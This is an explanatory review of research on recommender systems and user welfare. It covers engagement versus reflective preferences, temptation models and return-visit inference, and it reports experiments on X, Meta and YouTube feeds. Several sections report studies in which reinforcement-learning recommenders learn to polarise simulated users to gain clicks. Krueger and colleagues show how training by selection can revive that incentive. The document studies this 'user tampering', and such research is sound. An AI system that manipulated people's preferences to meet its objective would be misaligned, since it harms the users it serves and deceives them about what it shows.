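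That reason weakens as tastes become rarer. Suppose only one user in a hundred likes lute videos, but values them at 100 each. Matching users to videos would still more than double the total value, from 80 to about 179. But the test now loses the app 4.75 views, and the later gain is only 0.2 views per round, so the app needs 24 rounds to recover the loss. A platform that optimises engagement therefore has little reason to look for a taste that few people have, even if it matters a lot to them.

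*Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026), a study of Netflix, describes a more favourable case. In its model, a popular title is the fallback when the system fails to identify a viewer's favourite. Better predictions move people from the fallback to their favourite, and engagement rises. Part of the rise comes from viewers who would slightly prefer to watch nothing if the recommendation didn't add a "bonus" to their favourite's appeal. Whether these viewers gain depends on whether the bonus is a real benefit, such as saving them a search, or only the effect of prominent placement on the screen.

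Another Netflix study, *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025), makes no precise claims about welfare because the ways recommendations affect choices can have different welfare interpretations.

### Temptation and what else the user might do

Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, model which item people choose rather than how long they stay. Each item $i$ has an enrichment $e_i$, which is its real value to the user, and a temptation $t_i$, which is its immediate appeal. The user picks the option with the highest score

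$$c\,e_i + (1-c)\,t_i$$

where $c$ is the weight that the user gives to enrichment when choosing. The options always include one thing outside the platform, which might be better or worse than anything on it.

Suppose Paul's $c$ is 0.25. The guitar lesson has an enrichment of 8 and a temptation of 1, so it scores 0.25 × 8 + 0.75 × 1 = 2.75. The axe restoration, with 5 and 4, scores 4.25, and the feud clip, with 1 and 8, scores 6.25. On some evenings his alternative is going to bed, which has an enrichment of 6 and a score of 3. On others it is a gossip website, which has an enrichment of 0 and a score of 3.75.

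| What the app recommends | Result if the alternative is bed | Result if the alternative is the website |
|---|---|---|
| Guitar lesson | Goes to bed (6) | Visits the website (0) |
| Axe restoration | Watches it (5) | Watches it (5) |
| Feud clip | Watches it (1) | Watches it (1) |
| Axe restoration and feud clip | Watches the clip (1) | Watches the clip (1) |

Paul never watches the lesson, although it is the most enriching option. Similarly, one of the researchers rented *Lawrence of Arabia* on DVD, kept it at home for four months and returned it unwatched. The researcher finally saw the film on a 15-hour flight, where it had less competition.

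In the last row, adding the feud clip to the axe video lowers Paul's enrichment from 5 to 1, whereas in standard models of choice an additional recommendation can do little harm because people can ignore it. This effect also makes exploration more harmful than it was with the lute videos, since an app that tests many items will sometimes show a very tempting one to someone who would have chosen better without it.

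Anwar and colleagues prove that the best strategy is to recommend, in each round, the item that gives the highest expected enrichment, given the likely alternatives. If bed and the website are equally likely, recommending the lesson gives Paul 3 on average, and the axe video gives him 5. If bed is the alternative nine times out of ten, recommending the lesson gives him 5.4 on average, so the app should recommend it, and he will usually go to bed.

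The proof assumes that the platform knows everything except which alternative is available at that moment. In practice, the platform would have to estimate enrichment and temptation from choices and ratings. Anwar and colleagues assume that people give enrichment more weight when they rate an item than when they choose one, and that a short survey can measure how enriching their alternatives are on average.

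In simulations with 1,000 users and 250 items, their method produced more enrichment than ranking by clicks or by ratings. When the platform's items were generally better than the alternatives, ranking by clicks beat ranking by ratings, because people often chose a worse alternative over a highly rated item. So even a platform designed only to maximise enrichment needs information about what people will click.

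The researchers also tested the method on film ratings from MovieLens, a recommendation website. The data did not record which films people were choosing between, so the researchers simulated those choices. They also assumed that ratings measured pure enrichment, and treated their model's estimates as the truth about each viewer. The test shows that the method works on realistic ratings if the model is right, but it can't show that people choose films as the model describes.

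Uğurel and Yabe (2026), in *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*, apply a similar comparison to restaurants and other outings, where a disappointing choice also wastes the journey. One of their rules allows a recommendation only if the outing will probably be worth the trip. Another requires the outing to be nearly as good as the best option available to the user. If nothing qualifies, the system can make no recommendation and let people choose for themselves. Few operators of engagement-based recommenders have any reason to allow this.

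### Is the reflective self always right?

The two-self model's results depend on its assumption that unplanned viewing has no value. Suppose each video in Paul's second phase gives him 0.6 of enjoyment that ought to count. Each one then reduces his utility by 0.4 on balance instead of 1, and his utility at $p = 0.8$ is 3.4 rather than 1. If the enjoyment from each video is worth more than $W$, the longer visit is good for him, and his reflective self was wrong to want to leave.

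Plans can also be mistaken, as when Paul feels that he ought to be doing something useful but needs a rest. Asking him the next morning would not settle whether he should have rested, because he would again be judging on reflection and may have forgotten how tired he was. Kleinberg and colleagues explicitly start from the reflective point of view, but which point of view should define welfare is still disputed.

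Anwar and colleagues leave open whether enrichment means stated preferences, long-term benefits or something else. They reject the charge of paternalism, arguing that any recommender has to serve one self or the other. They also suggest letting people choose at the outset between their system and one based on engagement, and predict that users with two selves would always choose theirs. But the reflective self makes that initial choice, and Paul might choose differently at eleven at night, halfway through a feud.

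The case for trusting the reflective self is stronger when someone has repeatedly made the same judgement from experience. If Paul has regretted late-night gossip on forty evenings and still wants to avoid it, he is unlikely to be misinformed about what it is like. The lute example doesn't require choosing between selves, because each user has only one set of preferences and would agree that the platform had missed something.

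### What return visits can reveal

Instead of asking people what a visit was worth, Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, infer it from when they come back. These researchers at Meta assume that a moreish session makes someone likely to return soon, but that the effect fades quickly, while a useful session has a longer-lasting effect. They represent visits as a Hawkes process, in which each event temporarily raises the rate of further events. The rate of visits at time $t$ is

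$$\lambda(t) = \mu + \sum_{s<t} \left[a_1 b_1 e^{-b_1(t-s)} + a_2 b_2 e^{-b_2(t-s)}\right]$$

where $\mu$ is a base rate and the sum covers all past visits, each at its own time $s$. The numbers $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the further visits that a session is expected to trigger through impulse and through utility. They depend on what the user saw in that session. The constants $b_1$ and $b_2$ set how fast each effect fades, with $b_1$ larger than $b_2$.

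In most of the researchers' simulations, $b_1$ is 4 and $b_2$ is 1. Suppose time is measured in days, an evening of gossip has $a_1 = 0.4$ and $a_2 = 0.1$, and an evening of guitar lessons has $a_1 = 0.1$ and $a_2 = 0.4$. Each evening triggers half a visit on average, so counting visits would not distinguish them. Their timing differs, though. Immediately afterwards, the gossip adds 1.7 visits a day to Paul's rate and the lessons add 0.8. A day later, the gossip adds only 0.07 and the lessons add 0.15.

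Agarwal and colleagues prove that enough data on visits can separate the two effects if they fade at different rates. In simulations, recommending items by the estimated utility effect gave users the highest utility available. Recommending by both effects gave them only about half as much when the two conflicted even slightly. When both effects faded at the same rate, the method could not separate them.

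The proof also requires that what users see doesn't depend on when they visited before. A recommender that updates after every visit breaks this condition. The method also needs a lot of data. One experiment used 1,024 samples of 1,000 sessions each to learn about a single simulated user. A real person visiting ten times a day would take 280 years to produce that many sessions. Agarwal and colleagues suggest pooling data from people who behave alike, but those people might still benefit from different things.

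In the two-self model, by contrast, Paul opens the app whenever he expects any gain, so his return doesn't show whether a visit is worth 5 or 1, or even that he gains, unless his forecast is accurate. With $v = 1.5$ and $q = 0.9$, suppose he believes that $p$ is 0.5 when it is 0.9. He expects a gain of 4 and keeps coming back, but he watches 19 videos and loses 4. Visits and session length would both look good until he noticed his mistake.

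*The Value of Personalized Recommendations* states that higher retention should reflect greater welfare. This is more plausible for Netflix than for a free app, because a monthly bill gives subscribers a reason to reconsider, although some people keep paying for services they hardly use. A platform can also pursue retention for its own sake. In *Learning to Suggest Breaks* (2022), satisfying content makes people return more often, but extended use wears out their interest. The paper uses breaks to sustain long-term engagement, whereas Kleinberg and colleagues would use them to help people leave.

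Habit is a harder problem for any method based on return visits. Agarwal and colleagues' method can separate a fast effect from a slow one, but they assume that the slow one is utility. If Paul opens the app at nine every evening because he has done so for a year, and the habit would take months to fade, the method could count his visits as evidence of lasting satisfaction. The researchers leave long-term addictive behaviour out of their model and acknowledge that people may keep returning when their goals are not being met. They still expect return visits to be a better guide to utility than engagement is, when averaged across many users, and cite evidence that utility and retention tend to rise together.

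That expectation is reasonable where habits are weak or where people mostly form them around things they value. But Kleinberg and colleagues, who also leave habit formation out of their model, cite research suggesting that it may play a major role in overuse. If so, some of the apps with the most loyal users will be apps those users would rather open less often.

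## How recommendations change the preferences they measure

Recommenders can alter the tastes they measure, and the habits that apps create are one example. The computer scientist Stuart Russell made the best-known version of this argument in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). He argued that a system that maximises clicks changes what users like instead of looking for items they already like: "The solution is to change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable." He argued that people with more extreme political views are easier to predict, so these systems make people more extreme. In a later essay, *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he wrote that the effect may be contributing to polarisation in many countries.

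In *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, forum user zdgroff (2021) accepted that a sufficiently sophisticated system would change users' preferences to get more clicks, but doubted that existing systems did. zdgroff argued that changing people is hard, so the clicks gained that way might be tiny compared with random noise and with the clicks gained by showing people what they already like. A commenter offered a simpler explanation, in which the system shows extreme posts because they get clicks today, and people who see a lot of them become more extreme. On this account, the change is a side effect of pursuing immediate clicks, and the system doesn't need to look for ways to change users.

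### A feedback loop needs no incentive

Rossi, Polderman and Frasca (2019), in *The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations*, show how the simpler process could work. They model one reader and one news aggregator. Suppose the reader is Paul and the issue is whether his city should ban cars from its centre. His opinion $o$ runs from −1 (firmly against) to 1 (firmly in favour), and he starts mildly in favour, at 0.3. Each article has a position $p$, which is 1 if it supports the ban and −1 if it opposes it. In one of the model's examples, every article changes his opinion as follows:

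$$o_{t+1} = 0.15\,o_0 + 0.70\,o_t + 0.15\,p_t$$

His new opinion is a weighted average of his original opinion, his current one and the latest article. The headline influences him whether or not he clicks. He clicks with probability $(1 + o_t p_t)/2$, so he is more likely to click if he agrees. At the start, he would click 65% of supportive articles and 35% of hostile ones. One supportive article raises his opinion to 0.405 and his chance of clicking the next one to about 70%.

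The aggregator first shows Paul one article from each side. After that, it shows an article from the side with the higher click rate so far 95% of the time and one from the other side 5% of the time. This algorithm, an ε-greedy bandit, does not represent Paul's opinion or plan ahead.

Suppose supportive articles take the lead. The average position of the articles Paul sees is then 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9. His opinion stops drifting when $o = 0.15 \times 0.3 + 0.70\,o + 0.15 \times 0.9$, which gives $o = 0.6$. He supports the ban twice as strongly as before and clicks 77% of the time.

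But he might happen to click the first hostile article and ignore the first supportive one. If the hostile side keeps its lead, his opinion settles at −0.3. By then he really does prefer hostile articles, so his clicks seem to confirm that the aggregator was right about him. Showing the less-clicked side more often weakens both effects:

| Share of articles from the less-clicked side | Opinion and CTR if supportive articles lead | Opinion and CTR if hostile articles lead |
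|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.60, 77% | −0.30, 64% |
| 25% | 0.40, 60% | −0.10, 53% |
| 50% (random) | 0.15, 50% | 0.15, 50% |

In the top row, when supportive articles lead, CTR is 27 points higher than under random recommendations. If Paul's opinion had stayed at 0.3, the same feed would have had a CTR of 63.5%. So half of the gain comes from matching the opinion he already had, and the other half from changing it. In an A/B test that compared CTRs, the whole gain would look like better recommendations.

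Most simulated readers end up with more extreme opinions than they started with, but someone who starts at 1 settles at 0.95, because even this feed includes a few hostile articles. Rossi and colleagues chose the weights rather than measuring them on real readers, so we can't use the model to estimate how large the effect is in practice.

### When the objective rewards changing the user

Reinforcement learning trains a system to maximise rewards over time rather than only the next one. A typical objective is

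$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k r_{t+k}\Big]$$

where $r_{t+k}$ is the reward $k$ steps from now, such as 1 for a click, and the discount factor $\gamma$ sets how much later rewards count. If $\gamma$ is 0, only the next click matters. If it is 0.9, a click ten steps later counts for about a third as much as one now. If a recommendation changes what Paul will click next week, those later clicks are part of the total, so the system has an incentive to change him.

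Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, define this problem precisely. An algorithm exploits "user tampering" if it sometimes makes a different recommendation from the one it would have learned to make if recommendations had no effect on users' later preferences. This definition applies whether or not software can have intentions.

They tested the idea on simulated users who each received 30 political articles, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A strongly left-wing user initially clicked 40% of left-wing articles and 10% of the others. Some studies of social media have found that seeing opposing views can strengthen people's own, so in the simulation each article from the opposing side raised the user's click rate for their own side, up to 75%.

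Suppose ten right-wing articles are enough to reach that limit. Showing the left-wing user 30 left-wing articles yields 12 clicks on average. Showing ten right-wing articles and then 20 left-wing ones yields an average of 16, with 1 click on the right-wing articles and 15 on the left-wing ones. A system that counted only the next click would never choose the right-wing articles, because each is much less likely to get a click than a left-wing one.

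The trained system learned this kind of strategy. It spent roughly the first quarter of the session identifying which side a user was on, the second quarter showing mostly articles from the opposing side, and the second half showing articles the user now agreed with more strongly. It did the same to users whose preferences had not appeared in training. The simulation gave it no way to polarise centrists, so it showed them articles that matched their views.

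However, Kasirzadeh and Evans built the opportunity to gain clicks by polarising users into the simulation, so the result shows only that a learner can find such a strategy where one exists. A much simpler rule earned about as many clicks by recommending at random for the first third of the session and then keeping to the source with the best record. The random phase would have polarised some users by accident, so the comparison doesn't show exactly how many clicks tampering added, but it does suggest that the gain over a sensible alternative was small. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this more worrying, because training repeatedly led to the polarising strategy even though a less manipulative one would have done about as well.

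*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes checking how a recommender would change users' preferences before releasing it. The method trains a model on past slates (the sets of items shown to users) and users' choices from them to predict how preferences change. It then simulates the same users' future under the new recommender, one slate and one choice at a time.

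To decide which changes are suspicious, the method values the items a user chose in three ways: by the user's preferences at the time, by the user's initial preferences, and by the preferences the user would have developed with a random feed. As in matrix factorisation, the value is the inner product of a preference vector $u$ and an item vector $x$. A system trained to avoid unwanted changes maximises the expected total over time of

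$$u_t^\top x_t + \nu_1 u_0^\top x_t + \nu_2 (u_t^{\text{random}})^\top x_t$$

where $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$ set the weight of the two comparisons. With equal weights, simulated users got these totals:

| Recommender | By preferences at the time | By initial preferences | By preferences under a random feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
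| One-step, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Reinforcement learning, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without the penalty, reinforcement learning produced 31% more engagement than the one-step system (first column), but the items it chose would have been worthless to users judging by their original preferences. The one-step system shifted users' preferences in the same direction, but less, as a feedback loop would. The penalty kept preferences much closer to where they began, but it reduced the reinforcement learner's engagement by 30%. Carroll and colleagues describe that reduction as slight, though few companies would agree.

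The method worked almost as well when the system trained on a learned model of the simulated users instead of the true one, which matters because no platform has a true model of its users. But the simulation favoured manipulation, because its users drifted towards tastes that suited what they expected to see, and some tastes made users easier to serve by making their choices less random. The method also relies on an assumption about how preferences lead to choices, which could be badly wrong for real people.

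### How selection can bring the incentive back

A one-step bandit's objective doesn't include future clicks. Its regret compares each choice with the best one for that visit, treating the user's preferences as fixed. Companies might therefore hope to remove the incentive to change users' preferences by using systems that optimise only for the current visit. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) shows why this can fail.

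Researchers trained simple learners on a game in which a selfish move earns half a point more now but loses a full point in the next round. The learners counted only the current reward, so they should have been selfish every time, and with ordinary training they were. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. Many populations then learned to cooperate, giving up points now for more points later. Learners that happened to keep cooperating scored well, because each round they benefited from their own cooperation in the round before, and so they were copied.

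In a simulated news service, showing an article made users more interested in its topic, and users came back more often if they liked what they saw. Compared with ordinary training, population-based training made the recommender's click predictions more accurate and changed users' interests faster and further. This larger change appeared only with fairly accurate recommenders. At accuracies below 60%, population-based training changed users' interests less than ordinary training did.

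The mix of users changed too, usually until one type dominated. An audience can also become more predictable without anyone changing their mind, because the people who are hard to predict leave.

Krueger and colleagues tried to prevent these effects by moving each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that it wouldn't benefit from changes it had caused. This worked in the simple game but not in the news simulation.

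Platforms make a similar selection when they choose between rankers by long-run results. Suppose a company tests 20 one-step rankers for three months and keeps the ones with the best retention. If some of them happened to shift users towards tastes that are easy to satisfy, those rankers would have an advantage, even though no engineer looked for that effect and no ranker was designed to produce it. It is unknown whether the advantage is large enough to affect the choice in practice. zdgroff's point about noise applies here too, but a test on millions of users can detect differences too small to see in one person's clicks.

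### Creators respond to the ranking

Recommenders also affect what there is to recommend. Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, model creators who compete for recommendations in two ways. They can improve quality, which users like but which is expensive, or add tricks such as sensational titles, which users dislike but which are cheap. In one version, a video with quality $q$ and tricks $s$ has

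$$\text{value to the user} = q - \frac{s}{\tau} + 1, \qquad \text{engagement} = q + s$$

where $\tau$ is the user's tolerance for tricks. The user watches only if the value is at least zero.

Suppose $\tau$ is 1 for everyone and tricks take creators no effort. Under engagement ranking, creators add tricks until users are barely willing to watch, at $s = q + 1$. A video with no quality has tricks of 1 and engagement of 1. A video with a quality of 0.5 can have tricks of 1.5, so its engagement is 2. Both are worth nothing to the user. If the platform instead picked videos at random, creators would have no reason to add either quality or tricks, and each plain video would be worth 1. Engagement ranking therefore improves quality but leaves users worse off than random recommendations.

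This result depends on users having the same tolerance. In a related version with two kinds of user, Immorlica and colleagues found that engagement ranking did better than random recommendations in some cases and worse in others. The model also assumes that people know in advance what a video is worth to them, which is unrealistic for clickbait.

In the model, better videos also tend to use more tricks, because their quality makes up for the annoyance. This makes preferences harder to infer from clicks. If the best guitar teacher titles every lesson "You've been doing this WRONG", Paul will click on them, and a ranker may treat his clicks as a liking for that kind of title. A rival teacher with plain titles then gets fewer recommendations and has a reason to copy the style.

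Immorlica and colleagues looked for a link between good content and tricks in tweets that 1,730 people had rated in an earlier survey. They treated likes as a sign of quality and anger as a trick. Angrier tweets had slightly more likes, with a rank correlation of 0.13 in algorithmic feeds and 0.09 in chronological ones. But anger may attract likes directly, so this is weak evidence that good content and tricks go together.

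### Experiments on X, Meta and YouTube

The best evidence that a deployed feed algorithm changes people comes from an experiment on X. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) recruited active users in the United States in the summer of 2023 and paid them to use either the algorithmic or the chronological feed, assigned at random. About seven weeks later, 4,965 of them completed a final survey.

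Because 24% of the participants had been using the chronological feed beforehand, the experiment could test the effect of turning the algorithm on as well as off. The table gives the difference, in percentage points, between people who switched and similar people who stayed where they were:

| Outcome | Algorithm turned on | Algorithm turned off |
|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
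| Shared Republicans' policy priorities | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considered investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Had no positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Followed at least one conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the effects of turning the algorithm on were statistically significant, and none of the effects of turning it off were. Neither switch changed which party people supported or how they felt about the other side, and neither significantly affected their reported well-being. Opinions seem to have shifted mostly among Republicans and independents.

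Participants' feeds suggest how this happened. The algorithmic feed contained more posts by political activists than the chronological one (27% against 22%), far fewer by news organisations (11% against 27%), and somewhat more conservative posts. People who had switched to the algorithmic feed began to follow more conservative activists, so even their chronological feeds came to contain 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the chronological feeds of people who had never switched.

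This could explain why turning the algorithm off did so little. People who had used it for years kept following accounts they had found through it, so a chronological feed still reflected its past recommendations. But people who choose a chronological feed may also differ from other users in ways that make them react differently. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for age, education and similar characteristics, but acknowledge that they can't rule out differences in personality. The results for turning the algorithm on come from only about 1,200 people. X has since replaced the ranking model used in the study, so the direction and size of the effect may be different now.

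The null results from Meta fit this pattern. During the 2020 US election, academics working with the company moved some Facebook and Instagram users from the algorithmic feed to a chronological one. According to Gauthier and colleagues, this changed how much political content people saw and reduced their use of the platforms, but had no detectable effect on polarisation or political attitudes. Like the right-hand column of the table, the experiment covers only what happens when people stop using an algorithm, so it can't show that the algorithm had no effect when they started.

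*Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2024) used automated accounts to separate users' choices from the algorithm's. Each bot first watched videos from a real person's history. Some bots then continued with that history, while others followed a fixed rule, such as always clicking the top video in the sidebar or picking one at random from the homepage. Bots that relied on recommendations ended up watching more moderate videos than the real person had. When bots with a partisan history switched to moderate videos, the sidebar stopped reflecting that history after about 30 videos, though the homepage took longer. Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that, at least since YouTube changed its algorithm in 2019, what people watch has mostly reflected their own preferences.

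That is good evidence that YouTube's recommendations did not lead typical partisan viewers towards ever more extreme videos. But the bots had no opinions for recommendations to change. The study also starts from real viewers' preferences, which earlier recommendations may have partly shaped.

Together, these studies support a limited version of Russell's claim. A feed algorithm can change some political opinions within weeks, and the change can affect what people see afterwards. None of them tested whether users became easier to predict, which is central to his argument. They also did not measure changes in people's tastes in music, hobbies or gossip, which make up much of what recommenders learn about.

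They also don't show why the changes happened. X's algorithm favoured posts with high engagement, so a feedback loop could explain the results without any incentive to alter users. The owner's preferences could matter too. Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition suggests distinguishing an incentive from a loop by training the same system with and without the effect of recommendations on later preferences, then checking whether its recommendations differ. Outsiders can't do this with a commercial platform. A more practical experiment, proposed by zdgroff, would expose one group to a recommender and another to none, then put both in the same setting and compare how predictable they were.

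### When a changed preference is a harm

Even if researchers did all this and found that an app had changed Paul's tastes, they would still have to decide whether the change was bad for him. In Carroll and colleagues' simulation, reinforcement learning without a penalty was the best system by the preferences users had at the time and the worst by those they started with. If we judge by the later preferences, we could approve almost any change that was thorough enough. Judging by the earlier ones counts useful discoveries against the recommender, as it did in the Mirror simulation.

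The random-feed comparison avoids holding people to their first tastes, but a person who sees random videos may never find the teacher who would have made them love the guitar. Carroll and colleagues accept that many good changes fall outside the set they call "safe", and they treat falling outside it as a cautious warning signal rather than a definition of harm.

It helps to ask how the preference changed. When Paul tries a few guitar lessons and enjoys them, he has learned something true about the lessons and about himself. When he comes to support a car ban after seeing 19 supportive articles for every hostile one, he may have learned some true things, but he has a distorted idea of how the arguments compare. It is worse still if a system shows him articles because annoying him will make him click more later, since it selects them without regard to whether they will inform him.

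One reasonable test is whether Paul would keep his new preference if he knew how the app had chosen what he saw and had a fair look at what it left out. He would probably still like the guitar, but he might change his mind about the car ban, and his interest in actors' quarrels might or might not last. Merely continuing to hold a preference is weaker evidence. The X users who went on following activists may have found them persuasive for good reasons, but those accounts also kept showing them the same side of the argument.

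By this test, the X experiment doesn't establish that the participants were harmed. They may have seen good arguments they had missed before. But they also saw fewer posts from news organisations, and the survey measured which opinions they held rather than how well informed those opinions were.

Preventing all change in users' preferences would be a poor remedy. Kasirzadeh and Evans consider rewarding a system according to a fixed model of what the user originally liked, which would remove the incentive to tamper with those preferences. But someone who became interested in politics independently would keep getting a feed designed for their old interests. Krueger and colleagues distinguish between removing a system's incentive to change people and giving it an incentive to keep them the same. Removing the incentive to change people still leaves room for them to change their minds because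 of good arguments or evidence.

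## Studies comparing what people engage with and what they say they want

If Paul replies to the post claiming that self-taught guitarists never learn to play, the platform records his reply but not whether he was glad to see the post. Several groups of researchers have asked X users, Facebook users and news readers what they want, and compared the answers with what people clicked or what an algorithm showed them. The two often match, but they differ most clearly for political posts, replies and choices that people make in a hurry.

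### What Twitter users said about their tweets

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension copied the first ten tweets that the ranking algorithm would have shown each person, and covered the page so that nobody saw them before the survey. The researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. They mixed the two sets in random order and asked the same questions about every tweet, including whether the person wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter.

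The chronological tweets allow for people's own choices about whom to follow. If Paul follows a lot of angry people, both sets will contain anger, so the difference between the sets is a better measure of what the algorithm adds. The table gives that difference in standard deviations (SD), which measure how much the chronological tweets varied:

| Measure | Algorithmic minus chronological tweets |
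|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 SD |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 SD |
| Out-group animosity (hostility towards the other political side) | +0.24 SD |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 SD |
| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 SD |
| Reader's view of the opposing side | −0.17 SD |
| Reader wants such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 SD |
| Reader wants such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 SD |

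If anger follows a bell curve, a difference of 0.47 SD means that a random algorithmic tweet is angrier than a random chronological one about 63% of the time. By the same rough calculation, people would prefer the algorithmic tweet 52% of the time among all tweets, but only 45% of the time among political ones.

Twitter's algorithm served stated preferences slightly better than chronological order overall. Since it did worse on politics, it presumably did better on other subjects. Twitter's own A/B tests had found that people spent more time on the platform with the algorithm. Someone who looked only at time spent would have missed that people liked the algorithm's political tweets less than the ones they would have seen in chronological order.

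Anger may be part of the reason. Among political tweets, authors expressed 0.75 SD more anger in the algorithmic set, and readers felt 0.37 SD more. Milli and colleagues had expected the algorithm to make readers happier and less angry, because platforms test how well their rankings retain users, and pleasant feelings should bring people back. Readers did report more happiness, but also more anger, sadness and anxiety.

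The researchers then used people's answers to build a third timeline. They scored each tweet 1 if the person wanted to see tweets like it, 0 if the person was indifferent and −1 if the person did not want to see them. The timeline was the ten highest-scoring tweets out of about twenty, with ties broken at random. It contained less anger, sadness, anxiety, partisanship and out-group animosity than the algorithm's selection, and more happiness.

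A drawback of ranking tweets by what readers said they wanted was that they saw fewer from their political opponents, which accounted for almost all of the fall in partisanship. Almost all of the fall in animosity came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the opposing side stayed about as common. Readers' feelings about the two sides did not differ significantly between this timeline and the algorithm's. In another version, the researchers broke ties by favouring tweets with less out-group animosity, which greatly reduced hostile content without showing people more from their own side.

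The researchers assembled both timelines from tweets that people had already rated, and nobody used either one. The algorithm had picked about half of those tweets for engagement. A platform has far more tweets to choose from, and might find polite ones from opponents that people would welcome.

The participants were also younger than Twitter users in general and more likely to be Democrats. The chronological tweets are an imperfect baseline because some come from accounts that people found through the algorithm, as in the X experiment by Gauthier and colleagues, so the comparison may understate the algorithm's influence.

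### Personal values and the "For You" feed

In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked people about their general values rather than whether they wanted particular posts. In September and October 2024, they surveyed 715 American X users about 19 basic values, such as caring, tradition and hedonism. A browser extension collected posts from each person's "Following" feed, which contains posts from accounts they follow, and "For You" feed, which the algorithm ranks. A language model trained on human judgements labelled the values each post expressed.

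The researchers say the algorithm amplifies a value if posts expressing it from followed accounts are more likely to appear in the "For You" feed. The algorithm amplified rule conformity, societal security and tradition the most, and demoted caring, dependability, concern for all people and the preservation of nature.

Epstein and colleagues compared these results with people's own values using a rank correlation, which is 1 if two lists are in the same order, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. Among four of the values, for example, the order from most to least amplified was rule conformity, tradition, preservation of nature and caring. For these four, someone who ranks caring first, then nature, tradition and rule conformity has a correlation of −1, while someone who ranks tradition first, then caring, nature and rule conformity has a correlation of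 −0.4.

Across all 19 values, people's own rankings had an average correlation of 0.302 with how often the values appeared in posts from accounts they followed, and of −0.150 with the values that the algorithm amplified. People had chosen accounts that roughly matched their values, but the algorithm tended to pick the posts that matched them less well.

The table gives the results by party, with the correlations for people's own engagement in the 24 hours after the researchers collected their feeds:

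| Compared with people's own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Values the algorithm amplified | −0.229 | −0.041 |
| Values the algorithm amplified, in a second study | −0.199 | 0.037 |
| Posts they liked | 0.254 | 0.222 |
| Posts they reposted | 0.408 | 0.284 |
| Posts they replied to | −0.070 | 0.056 |

The second study, a preregistered replication, confirmed the difference between the parties. It found a small positive correlation for Republicans, so the evidence that the algorithm works against users' values is much stronger for Democrats. Both groups thought the algorithm was closer to their values than it was. The correlation between their own values and those they believed it amplified was 0.031 for Democrats and 0.162 for Republicans.

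These correlations reflect only the order of the values, not how strongly the algorithm favoured each one. The researchers also seem to have estimated one pattern of amplification from many people's feeds and compared it with each person's values. If so, the results show that the algorithm's general tendencies suit some people better than others, but not how well it learned any one person's tastes.

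In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues developed a way to re-rank feeds by users' values and suggested that engagement may favour individualistic values. Epstein and colleagues found only partial support for this. The algorithm amplified individualistic values slightly more than collectivist ones on average, but the group of values it amplified most was conservation (such as tradition and security), which is collectivist.

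### Why replies differ from likes

People use likes and reposts mainly to show approval. A repost also shows the post to the person's own followers, which gives people a reason to choose posts they would stand behind. This probably explains why reposts matched people's values best. A reply can also express approval, but it is the easiest way to object. If Paul often replies to strangers to argue that self-taught guitarists can play perfectly well, many of his replies will be to posts he thinks are wrong.

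Epstein and colleagues suggest that this creates a loop. When someone replies to an objectionable post, the algorithm predicts that they are more likely to reply to such posts and shows them more. Replies made up only 6.8% of the participants' recorded likes, reposts and replies. But Twitter's 2023 formula weighted a reply 27 times as heavily as a like, so the 68 replies in every 1,000 actions would carry as much weight as 1,836 likes.

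The loop could be stronger for Democrats because the posts with the most engagement across the platform tended to express values closer to Republicans', so Democrats would see more posts they wanted to argue with. Epstein told 404 Media that Democrats might also be more inclined to respond to such posts, but that he did not want to speculate about the cause (404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026)).

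The evidence for the loop is thin. The data on personal engagement cover 961 actions by 149 people. If 6.8% of those were replies, the correlations for replies are based on about 65 actions, divided between two parties. The study also observed people only briefly and did not change anyone's ranking, so it could not test whether replying to a disagreeable post brings more of the same.

Stanford HAI's account of the study, *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), reports that people engage more with posts they disagree with than with posts they like. The study's correlations do not support this for engagement in general, because likes and reposts made up over 90% of the recorded actions and both matched people's values.

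X did not answer 404 Media's request for comment, but Nikita Bier responded to this study with his remarks about replies and ragebait, which Engadget also reported. He said that the algorithm no longer favours replies in this way, and that a "15x" boost for friends' posts began in July 2026 and cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. The published code shows only a fourfold increase. Even if ragebait did fall that much, researchers would have to repeat the study to find out whether the feed now fits people's values any better.

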